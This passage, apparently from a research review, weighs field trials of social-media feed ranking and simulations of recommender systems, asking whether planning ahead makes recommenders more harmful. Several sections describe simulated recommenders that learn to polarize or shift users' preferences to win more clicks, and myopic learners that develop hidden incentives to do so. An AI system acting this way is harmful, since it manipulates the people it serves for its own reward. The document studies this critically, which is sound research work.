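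Gauthier and colleagues checked several steps of this explanation. Hundreds of participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the ranked feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3 percent of the ranked feed and 26.7 percent of the chronological one. People whose ranking was switched on became more likely to follow conservative activists. After the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) than among people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups had not differed in this way before the trial. People who switched the ranking off kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

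Still, no participant in the trial switched to the ranked feed and then back. The claim that the influence persists comes from comparing two different groups of people. The ranked feed was the default, so everyone in the smaller experiment had at some point chosen to avoid it. They were slightly older, and 63 percent had a college education, compared with 56 percent of the others. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits left the results much the same, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

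A significant effect in one group and an insignificant effect in another do not by themselves show that the two effects differ. For the combined index, switching the algorithm off moved opinion by +0.017 standard deviations, whereas a full reversal would have moved it by −0.124. The gap is about 2.9 standard errors, which chance is unlikely to explain. For the question on the Trump investigations alone, the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so a reader could not be confident of any asymmetry from that question alone.

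Trials in which people leave a platform offer some further support, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation lowered reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. This evidence is indirect, since people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts and gain free time.

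If the explanation is right, a ranker can have lasting effects without planning for them. It only has to predict which post a user will react to next, and the effects last because the user keeps following accounts found through the feed. An assessor should therefore not treat persistence as a sign of long-term planning. The explanation also depends on X showing people posts from accounts they did not follow. A feed that mixed in strangers' posts at random would lead to new follows too, so the trial can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of showing strangers' posts.

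The trial also cannot show why the ranked feed favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the ranker promoted the most engaging political content, which happened to be more conservative in that setting. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues mention that a platform owner's preferences may also matter, but under either explanation, people at X chose the ranker's criteria.

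### Removing personalization in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much larger trial on an Indian video and image app, under the pseudonym "TipTop". The app's ranker normally learns each user's tastes and is designed to keep them online. From February to December 2023, 2 million randomly chosen users got feeds that ignored their tastes, while another 6 million kept the usual ranking. The main analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version. They had agreed to experiments in the app's terms of service but did not know they were in one, which avoids the problem that volunteers may be unusual or behave differently under observation.

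The engineers kept the ranking software running but replaced the numbers that represented each user's tastes with random ones close to the average user's. The trial therefore tested the effect of removing personalization, and it changed the software's other features less than a switch to a chronological feed would have.

In the first month, an average user with the usual ranking saw 19 posts that Google's Perspective software rated as toxic. Users without personalization saw 27 percent fewer and spent 35 percent less time on the app. Kalra attributes the drop in toxic views mainly to lower use of the app by people with a strong interest in such posts. The averages are roughly consistent with that. Without personalization, users viewed 35 fewer posts out of about 247, which at the usual rate of toxicity would remove 2.7 toxic posts, slightly more than half of the reduction.

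The effect varied greatly between users. Among those who had seen the most toxic content before the trial, users given the simpler feed saw about half as much as similar users with the usual ranking. Among those who had seen the least, users given the simpler feed saw about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, because the ranker had been limiting their exposure. Anyone who claims that less agentic feeds are safer has to account for this second group.

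Users also compensated for the change. They shared 20 percent fewer toxic posts, but sharing fell less than exposure because they became 18 percent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. In a survey, the heaviest consumers of toxic posts said they were spending more time on other apps. Kalra concludes that much of this behaviour is driven by people's tastes, which the feed hardly changes.

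That conclusion may be too strong. The trial switched personalization off for people who already had it, as the Facebook and Instagram trial did with ranking, so it can't show whether the ranker had helped form those tastes in earlier years. The survey found no difference in political attitudes, but it could rule out only changes of 5 percentage points or more. An effect the size of those on X would have been near the limit of what it could detect.

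### What null results leave open

A null result in these trials is good evidence against the prediction that users will become noticeably less polarized within a few months if a platform stops ranking their feeds. The trials therefore offer little support to legislators who want to require chronological feeds to reduce polarization.

Trials lasting seven weeks or three months can't rule out an effect that builds slowly. Suppose ranking moved an attitude by 0.005 standard deviations a month. After three months the effect would be 0.015 standard deviations, which a trial as precise as Guess and colleagues' would miss about four times in five. If it kept building at the same rate, after five years it would be 0.3 standard deviations, or about 15 percentage points on an evenly split question. There is no evidence that such an effect exists, and real effects often fade.

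A feed's immediate effects can also differ from its lasting ones. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports how Twitter users said they felt about each political side after reading individual tweets. They felt worse about the other side after tweets from the engagement-based feed than after tweets from the chronological one. Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes two weeks to three months after their trial began and found no such difference, which is compatible with the Twitter result if the feeling fades.

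The same study points out that Guess and colleagues' design misses any effect of ranking on what people post. This is probably the most serious limitation for assessing the agency claim, which is about harm to whole societies. Suppose ranking has made publishers so much angrier that everyone feels 5 points colder towards the other side, whichever feed they use, and that a user's own ranked feed adds 1 point more. The trial would measure only the 1-point difference between the two groups and miss the 5 points they share.

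Kalra counts it as a strength that a trial on 1 percent of users left content creators' incentives unchanged. This is a strength for measuring the effect on individual users. To measure the effect on a society, a platform would have to pick entire countries or language communities at random, change their ranking, and keep the change in place long enough for publishers to adapt.

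## Reading trials that re-rank feeds for a different goal

Some researchers have kept an automated ranker but changed what it favours, instead of switching people to a chronological feed. If the harm changes too, the objective is probably the reason, because the system is about as agentic as before.

Most of these researchers worked without the platforms' help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, explains that volunteers install a browser extension that intercepts the posts a platform sends and reorders them before they appear on screen. The platform's own ranker still runs first. The extensions in these trials worked only in desktop browsers, so participants who also used a phone app saw the ordinary feed there.

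### Why people engage with posts they do not want

Engagement is a flawed objective when people click on things they don't value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model such a user in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. The user has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a considered side, which weighs the time against other ways of spending it. The considered side decides whether to open the app, but the impulsive side can then keep the user scrolling.

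In a simplified example with invented numbers, the first 10 posts in a visit are worth 1 point each to the user's considered side, and later posts are worth nothing. Reading any post takes time worth 0.4 points. After the tenth post the considered side wants to stop, but each post has some chance of tempting the user to read one more.

| Chance of being tempted to read one more | Average posts read | Value to the considered side |
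|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 − 4.0 = +6.0 |
| 90% | 19 | 10 − 7.6 = +2.4 |
| 95% | 29 | 10 − 11.6 = −1.6 |

A ranker trained to increase reading would choose the most tempting posts. It needs only an estimate of whether the user will keep going after each one, so it can do this without planning ahead or changing what anyone wants. If the chance of continuing is 95 percent, the user's considered side would be better off deleting the app, and the platform would eventually notice. At 90 percent, the user still gains something from each visit and keeps coming back, so the usage figures look excellent. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume a platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy, but it still goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do.

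*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 4,120 people that supports part of this model. Some participants saw more toxic posts than others, and they were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18 percent. The researchers also asked how much money people would need to read similar posts again. There was some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that they disliked what had drawn them in. There was no such difference for a post that was merely profane, and people found it more entertaining than a cleaner version. Engagement therefore differs from what people want for some toxic posts, but not for all of them.

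### Ranking by what Twitter users said they wanted

Smitha Milli and colleagues looked for the same divergence in real feeds. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. An extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers got the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Many did this more than once, giving 1,730 sets of ratings.

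Tweets that readers judged hostile to the author's political opponents made up 11.6 percent of the ranked feed and 8.5 percent of the chronological one. Authors in the ranked feed sounded angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27, and felt worse about the other political side, by 0.17. They wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18), even though Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site.

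The researchers then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement feed, and its tweets made readers happier. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and the feed carried fewer tweets from political opponents. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the simulated feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side.

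This is weaker evidence than a trial, because nobody used the third feed. Each person's pool held only about 18 different tweets, since some appeared in both lists, and Twitter's engagement ranker had chosen more than half of them. People's ratings were also used both to choose the feed and to score it. People presumably want tweets that make them happy, so a feed of tweets they said they wanted was likely to score well on happiness.

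### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed participants' real X feeds. Their browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

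The researchers ran two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 paid volunteers who identified as Democrats or Republicans. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added more hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group and lasted ten days, with no changes to the feeds for the first three.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
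|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, out of 100 | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The figures in brackets are 95 percent intervals. Both come close to zero, so either experiment alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more persuasive, because separate groups of people moved in opposite directions, as predicted. If moving the posts had no effect, a pair of results this strong would occur about three times in 1,000. The effect on anger had disappeared by the final survey. That survey came the day after the experiments ended, so the effect on warmth might have faded soon afterwards too.

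In the trial by Gauthier and colleagues, turning X's ranking on or off had no significant effect on affective polarization. Changing which posts the feed favoured apparently did more than removing the ranking, although the two trials took place a year apart and measured polarization differently.

The experiments show that hostile posts make people feel colder towards the other party, but they don't show that X's ranker places such posts above milder political ones. The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reports that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. An engagement objective might therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

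### Complete rankers on Bluesky

An extension can reorder, remove or add posts, but it starts from posts the platform's ranker has already selected. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders supply entire feeds, so a team led by William Brady could build every ranker in its trial. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the results. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 users received an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or one that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters and promoted constructive posts.

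The engagement feed showed roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The alternative ranker reduced toxic and outraged content relative to the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

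Of these trials, this one best isolates the effect of the objective, because the researchers controlled two complete rankers with different goals. Its main findings are about what people saw and what they believed about others, which may or may not lead to further harm. The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a more politically mixed platform.

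### Five rankers over six months

The longest trial came out of a competition among researchers to design better feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested three winning entries and two rankers of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants got either the platforms' usual ranking or one of these:

- one that promoted posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
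- the same ranker, but also demoting insults, moral outrage and similar content;
- one that replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- one that replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both sides to value;
- one that added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

On average, the five new rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Two rankers had significant effects individually: the one that also demoted outrage (−0.042) and the one that added news (−0.044). Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy and support for political violence did not change significantly.

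Stray and colleagues consider the 1.5 points similar to the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found. But Piccardi's figure includes only the increase in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points also includes how much cooler participants in the longer trial became towards their own. Their warmth towards the other party therefore rose by less than 1.5 points.

The overall effect is also close to the limit of what the trial could detect. The researchers had ten primary outcomes, and ten independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 40 percent of the time even if none of the rankers had any effect. All five estimates for polarization are in the same direction, which is mildly reassuring, but they aren't independent because they share a control group. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and only 3,739 answered the last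 survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that some groups lost more people than others, so dropout probably didn't create the effect, but those who stayed may be unusual.

This result is compatible with the 2020 Facebook and Instagram trial, which found no significant effect. That trial had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.027, by the estimate in the previous section. It also tested a chronological feed, which showed people more political content.

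In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team predicts larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranker. The ranker would then reach phones, people who became less polarized would share less divisive material, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. These expectations are sensible, but a trial on scattered individuals can't test the last two.

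### The cost in time and enjoyment

If a better objective drives users away, companies have a reason to keep the old one. Besides their survey, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a field experiment with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from some of them. It hid about 7 percent of the text items those users would have seen and cut the average toxicity by 73 percent. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2 percent, and saw 27 percent fewer advertisements there.

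Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A company that cleaned up its feed alone might therefore lose some of its audience to competitors. Participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter. This suggests that some of the benefit would reach people outside the experiment, and that comparing treated with untreated users understates the effect of a platform-wide change.

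Hiding posts is closer to oversight than to a new objective, because the platforms' rankers still optimized for engagement and the extension filtered the results. It also leaves users with less to read, which may explain why other trials found smaller losses. In the six-month trial, time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. Stray and colleagues do not know why X differed, but the increase shows that X's ranking did not maximize the time users spent there. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X in their preprint, although The Decoder reports a slight decrease in its coverage of the published version.

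These losses are small beside the 35 percent fall in use that Kalra found after removing personalization from the Indian app, a change that reduced exposure to toxic posts by only 27 percent. The trials defined toxic content differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a company could reduce exposure to hostile posts while losing much less use if it changed a ranker's goal instead of making the ranker less effective.

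Across the five rankers, participants rated their experience of the platforms slightly lower, by 0.038 standard deviations. The drop was largest for the ranker that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes, and it was not significant for the one that demoted outrage. News about political opponents might be unpleasant to read even if it makes people less hostile.

### What stayed the same

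On the scale used for the earlier cases, these changes barely altered the systems' agency. Software still ordered the posts without human approval, and no new ranker planned further ahead than the one it replaced. The extensions arguably added a little agency, since a language model now judged posts using general descriptions of what to look for. Feeds could therefore be made less hostile without reducing the software's agency, which counts against the simple rule that more agency means more harm.

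But none of these trials varied the algorithm's agency, meaning how widely it searched, so they cannot show whether agency makes a bad objective worse. In the earlier numerical model, a wider search doubled the harm under the engagement score and more than doubled the benefit under the right score. In the six-month trial, the extension worked from the first 30 to 50 posts that a platform supplied, a small fraction of what the platform could have shown.

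Bluesky would be a good place to vary both the ranker's objective and the number of posts it searches. Researchers could give users either an engagement ranker or an alternative, and have each ranker select from either 50 posts or 5,000. If agency amplifies whatever objective it serves, searching 5,000 posts should make the engagement feed more hostile and the alternative feed less hostile. If the engagement feed were equally hostile at both sizes, the objective alone would explain most of the harm.

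### Whose goal replaces engagement

A trial can show that a new objective reduces hostility, but someone still has to decide whether less hostility is better. Piccardi and colleagues count opposition to bipartisanship as one sign of a harmful post, but a voter who thinks the other party is dangerous might consider this opposition a duty. They found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in the effect on warmth. That is reassuring about readers, but it does not guarantee that the language model treated each party's writers equally.

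Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself" and was only reducing the influence of extreme users. Yet Northwestern University says the ranker also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, which required someone to define both categories. Stray and colleagues are more open about such judgments. They acknowledge that designing feeds to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions, and say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Sixty-two percent of their participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Jigsaw, a Google unit, helped fund the two rankers that used its own classifiers.

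Letting users decide does not settle the matter either, since ranking by Twitter users' stated wishes removed attacks on their own side and kept attacks on the other. Any replacement for engagement is also a proxy. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance but dropped their nuance classifier after finding that it mostly responded to comment length. On a platform that used it, people could have moved up the feed by padding what they wrote.

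## Testing whether planning ahead makes recommenders more harmful

The re-ranking trials changed a feed's goal but left its agency almost the same. A direct test of the agency claim would keep the goal the same and change how far ahead the recommender plans. Engineers can do this by lengthening the horizon, the period over which the system adds up its reward.

Suppose a recommender shows one of two items in each round. Item A earns 0.5 clicks on average every time. Item B earns 0.3 the first time, but seeing it changes the user so that B earns 0.9 in every later round. A myopic system, which picks the item that earns the most clicks in the current round, shows A. A system that maximizes total clicks over two rounds picks B, because 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 clicks is more than 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The second system causes a preference shift (a change in what the user wants) because the shift brings more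 clicks, even though nobody programmed it to change the user.

The weaker the influence, the further ahead a system has to look to gain clicks by using it. Showing B first loses 0.2 clicks. If B later got 0.52 clicks a round instead of 0.9, each later round would recover only 0.02 clicks, and the system would have to count more than ten later rounds to come out ahead.

It is reasonable to treat the planning horizon as part of the system's agency, because both systems count clicks and Chan and colleagues list long-term planning as a characteristic of agency. A critic could still say that "clicks this month" is a different objective from "the next click".

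### Simulated users with and without planning

Nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly, so most researchers have studied this incentive with simulated users. Carroll and colleagues come closest to comparing planning horizons directly. They represent each user's taste as a point on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. In each round the recommender offers a selection of items, and the user tends to pick one that suits their current taste. Users' tastes then drift towards those they expect the recommender to serve well, an idea from an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users also choose less randomly when their tastes are in some parts of the circle, especially near 270 degrees, so the recommender can get more engagement from users whose tastes it has moved there.

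Carroll and colleagues trained two recommenders to increase engagement, one myopic and one that planned ahead. The planner got 31 percent more engagement (7.49 against 5.71). The researchers then calculated how much the same items would have been worth to users who had kept their original tastes. The myopic system scored 1.99 and the planner −0.08. Judged by the tastes users would have developed after seeing random items, the myopic system scored 2.01 and the planner −1.09. The planner's extra engagement therefore came from users whose tastes had shifted. The myopic system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

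The researchers also trained both kinds of system on a different objective, the sum of engagement and the second and third measures. The table gives this sum for each system.

| Objective in training | Myopic | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 9.69 | 6.33 |
| Engagement plus the other two measures | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Planning made the result worse under the first objective and better under the second, as wider search did in the earlier numerical model. The improvement in the second row is less impressive because those systems were trained on the same sum that the table reports, and a planner ought to do better at any total it is trained to increase. The first row does not have this problem, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Their result shows that planning can cause such shifts, but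 not how often it does.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, instead assumed that political posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent. They based this on research which found that seeing opponents' views on social media can increase polarization. Their recommender shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on any other.

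Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average. With 20 posts still to come, showing the right-wing post increases total clicks if it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post by more than 1.5 percentage points. With only one post to come, the increase would have to exceed 30 points.

The recommender learned to exploit this. It identified which side the user was on in about the first quarter of the sequence, mostly showed opposing posts in the second quarter, and then switched to posts from the user's own side. With the centrist user, whom it could not polarize, it followed the user's tastes.

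A much cruder policy got about as many clicks. It showed random posts for the first ten rounds and then showed only posts from the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm learned to polarize people even though a gentler policy would have got about as many clicks. The result could also mean that a company would lose little by giving up the planning. But about three of the crude policy's ten random posts would also have come from the opposing side, so it must have polarized users to some extent. Kasirzadeh and Evans compare the two policies' rewards but not how polarized each left its users, so their simulation can't show how much harm the planning added.

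### Myopic systems that act as if they plan

Setting a system to count only the next click does not guarantee that it will behave that way. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested learners set to ignore all future reward. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Refusing always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds one point to the next round, so a learner that ignores future reward should refuse.

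Ordinary learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then added an outer training loop, which ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners then often cooperated, because those that had happened to cooperate earlier had higher scores when the loop copied the best performers. One common learning method showed this unwanted behavior even without the loop, mostly cooperating in three of five runs.

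Krueger and colleagues next added the loop to a simulated news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. They assumed that people become more interested in any topic they see at the top of the page, and that people who like what they see use the service more. With the loop, the recommender was more accurate and users' interests changed sooner and further. When systems with and without the loop were equally accurate, those with it changed users' interests more if accuracy was above 60 percent and less if it was below. This suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the opportunity to change users' interests.

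Interests in this simulation change under any recommender by design, but changing the training method increased the shift even though the measured objective stayed exactly the same. An assessor who looks only at the reward formula may therefore grade planning too low. A company has a similar outer loop if its software automatically tries out many rankers and keeps the ones whose users are most active a month later, even if each ranker predicts only the next click.

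### Removing the reward for changing users

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to remove the incentive in the same news simulation. They illustrate the idea with a robot fetching an ice cream. A person blocks the short path, and the robot would earn more by pushing them into the river than by taking the long way round. Farquhar and colleagues score the robot as if the person were still on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing. If the person falls in by accident, the robot can still take the short path.

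The simplest version follows the earlier proposal by Everitt and colleagues and counts the clicks the news recommender would have received if users' interests had not changed. Another version estimates how those interests would have changed under random recommendations. All the versions slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy.

None of them stopped the drift, however. Even random recommendations caused some, since these users grow more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which strengthens those interests whether or not the system gains by it. Removing a system's incentive to change people therefore doesn't guarantee that it will leave them unchanged. Planning also can't explain all of the drift, because a myopic recommender has the same side effect.

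Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that, under the simplest version, someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting few political posts, because the system would still be using outdated information about their tastes.

### A simulation in which planning helped

A longer horizon can also make a recommender better for its users. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) simulated users who have longer sessions when they see higher-quality items. The researchers, most of them at Google, gave the myopic and the planning systems the same objective, engagement. The best planner got 5 percent more engagement than the myopic system (174.6 against 166.3). Its items were also of higher average quality, at −0.31 against −0.54. Random items scored −0.59.

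The planner chose better items because they kept people on the service longer. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a planner rewarded for engagement did better by moving people away from their original tastes. The results differ mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about users. The effect of planning on people therefore depends on what brings them back to the service, which a simulation can't determine.

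### What YouTube's recommenders plan for

Ie and colleagues also tested planning on YouTube's users. For three weeks, a small share of them got homepage recommendations from a ranker that estimated their total engagement over multiple days, giving less weight to later visits. The other users kept the normal ranker, which estimated immediate engagement. Both rankers had the same network structure and inputs, and both also used other predictions, such as clicks. Users with the planning ranker had sessions with significantly more engagement time.

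A public field trial has therefore compared planning horizons under nearly the same objective, but it reports only engagement, which either better service or successful manipulation would increase. The trial did not measure whether people's tastes changed, whether they were glad to have spent the extra time, or whether they became more hostile to anyone.

The planning was also fairly limited. The new ranker learned how much engagement tended to follow each video under the existing recommendations, then picked the videos that tended to be followed by the most engagement. It did not plan a whole sequence of its own. Repeating the process could gradually produce more elaborate strategies, since each new version would learn from the results of the last.

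*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes another YouTube system, which selects candidates from millions of videos. It learns to increase total future clicks or watch time, again giving less weight to later activity. It can't experiment freely on users, so it learns mostly from records of what older recommenders showed and how people responded.

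To correct for this, the engineers weight each recorded recommendation by the new system's probability of making it divided by the old systems' probability. A full correction would multiply these ratios over all the recommendations that followed. If the new system were twice as likely as the old ones to make each of ten recommendations in a row, the weight would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a few rare sequences would dominate the training. Chen and colleagues therefore use only the first ratio. The system can learn that a certain video often comes before long viewing, but it would probably struggle to learn a strategy like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the early posts help only if the right ones follow.

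Chen and colleagues report that live experiments showed improvements in users' "long term satisfaction", which they judge from signals such as clicks and watch time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), each stage of the system was tested against the one before it. The stages differed in how they corrected for the old records and for showing several videos at once, but not in how far ahead the system planned, so the gains are not evidence about planning.

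*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends these methods by adding up reward over a sequence of recommendations and multiplying the ratios over several steps. This should make it easier to learn sequences that work only as a whole. Its horizon is still a session, far shorter than the months or years over which critics fear that feeds change people.

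Kasirzadeh and Evans name Facebook as another company that has adopted reinforcement learning. But one of the two papers they cite is about how often to deliver a product, a different task from choosing posts. A list of companies that use reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence about how far ahead their feeds plan.

### Audits of YouTube with bots

If YouTube's recommender were steering people towards extreme politics, someone who always followed its suggestions should end up watching more and more partisan videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested this with automated accounts that copied real people. They took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from a panel of US users, deliberately including many from far-right viewers, who accounted for only about 1 percent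 of the panel's histories.

For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the real person's. The gap was widest for people who had watched the most far-right content, and it hardly changed over the 60 videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long far-right history.

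This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not, on average, leading people step by step towards the far right in the period after its 2019 changes. It is much weaker evidence about planning. Bots have no tastes to change, so the study measures what YouTube recommends, not how its recommendations affect people. The real viewers had also been seeing YouTube's recommendations, so what Hosseinmardi and colleagues call their preferences may partly result from earlier recommendations. Gauthier and colleagues' trial on X suggested that a feed can have this kind of lasting influence through the accounts people start to follow.

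An average can also hide harm to a small group. Researchers on another YouTube study warned that even slight amplification can do damage across so many users, according to Paul in *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*. About 247 million Americans use YouTube regularly, so a harm affecting one in a thousand of them would reach about 247,000 people.

### Experiments on short-term exposure

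For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and controlled what it recommended. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering the survey questions.

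This study can't rule out manipulation by recommenders, though people sometimes cite it as if it could. Twenty-three minutes is too short to detect a slow change, and the researchers chose the recommendations themselves instead of leaving them to a system that plans. The study is still relevant to the simulations, in which a few dozen recommendations at most are enough to change what people want. If political attitudes barely change in one sitting, a recommender that plans only to the end of the session has little to gain from trying to change them, and would probably do better by finding videos that people already like.

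A longer horizon could change that. In the opening example, a weak influence became worth using once the system counted enough later rounds. Tastes in entertainment may also shift more easily than political opinions. Someone can get used to watching ten short clips in a row without changing any of their opinions.

### When a changed preference is a harm

Even a proven shift in preferences would not show harm. In the opening example, item B could be a first chess lesson, which is dull but leads to a hobby, or a gambling video. The clicks would be the same, and a planner would choose B either way.

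Carroll and colleagues suggest two standards. The first compares people's tastes with their initial tastes, under which the chess lesson would count as a problem. The second compares them with the tastes people would have developed if they had seen random items. This allows for ordinary change, but a random feed isn't especially healthy and would rarely teach anyone chess. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from either standard as a reason to investigate, and they do not want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

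Farquhar and colleagues avoid ranking preferences, since a ranking may be impossible or unethical for things like political views. They ask only whether the system has an incentive to change people. That is a sensible rule for engineers, but it doesn't identify harm. A system without that incentive can still make people miserable, and a system with it might change them in harmless ways, such as by getting them interested in chess.

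A better standard for judging harm is whether people would accept the change if they understood it. Researchers could describe the likely change to people before it happens, ask again later, and treat a change that people reject both times as harmful. Asking only afterwards isn't enough, since people whose tastes have changed may approve of the new ones because they now have them. Researchers would also need measures that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as sleep, debt or hostility towards other people. Hostility matters most for the agency claim, since people may be happy with a change that makes them more hostile to others.

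### The missing field trial

No public field trial has compared recommenders with the same objective but different planning horizons and also measured whether users' preferences changed or users were harmed. The evidence that planning ahead makes recommenders more harmful therefore comes from simulations, in which the researchers decided how users would react.

The trial by Ie and colleagues shows that a platform could run the missing experiment. It could randomly assign users to rankers that optimize engagement over the next click, the next session or the next three months, run them for at least six months, and survey users about their well-being and attitudes. At the end, the platform would give everyone the same ranker for a few weeks. If the groups still chose different videos from the same selection, their tastes had probably changed.

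Repeating the test at the same planning horizons with a second objective, such as whether people later say a video was worth their time, would test the pattern that Carroll and colleagues found in simulation. If longer planning did harm under the engagement objective and good under the other, agency would be strengthening the effects of whichever objective the recommender was given. If longer planning did harm under both, the result would be the first strong evidence from real users that planning is dangerous in itself.

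## Testing whether learning alone produces harm in pricing and trading

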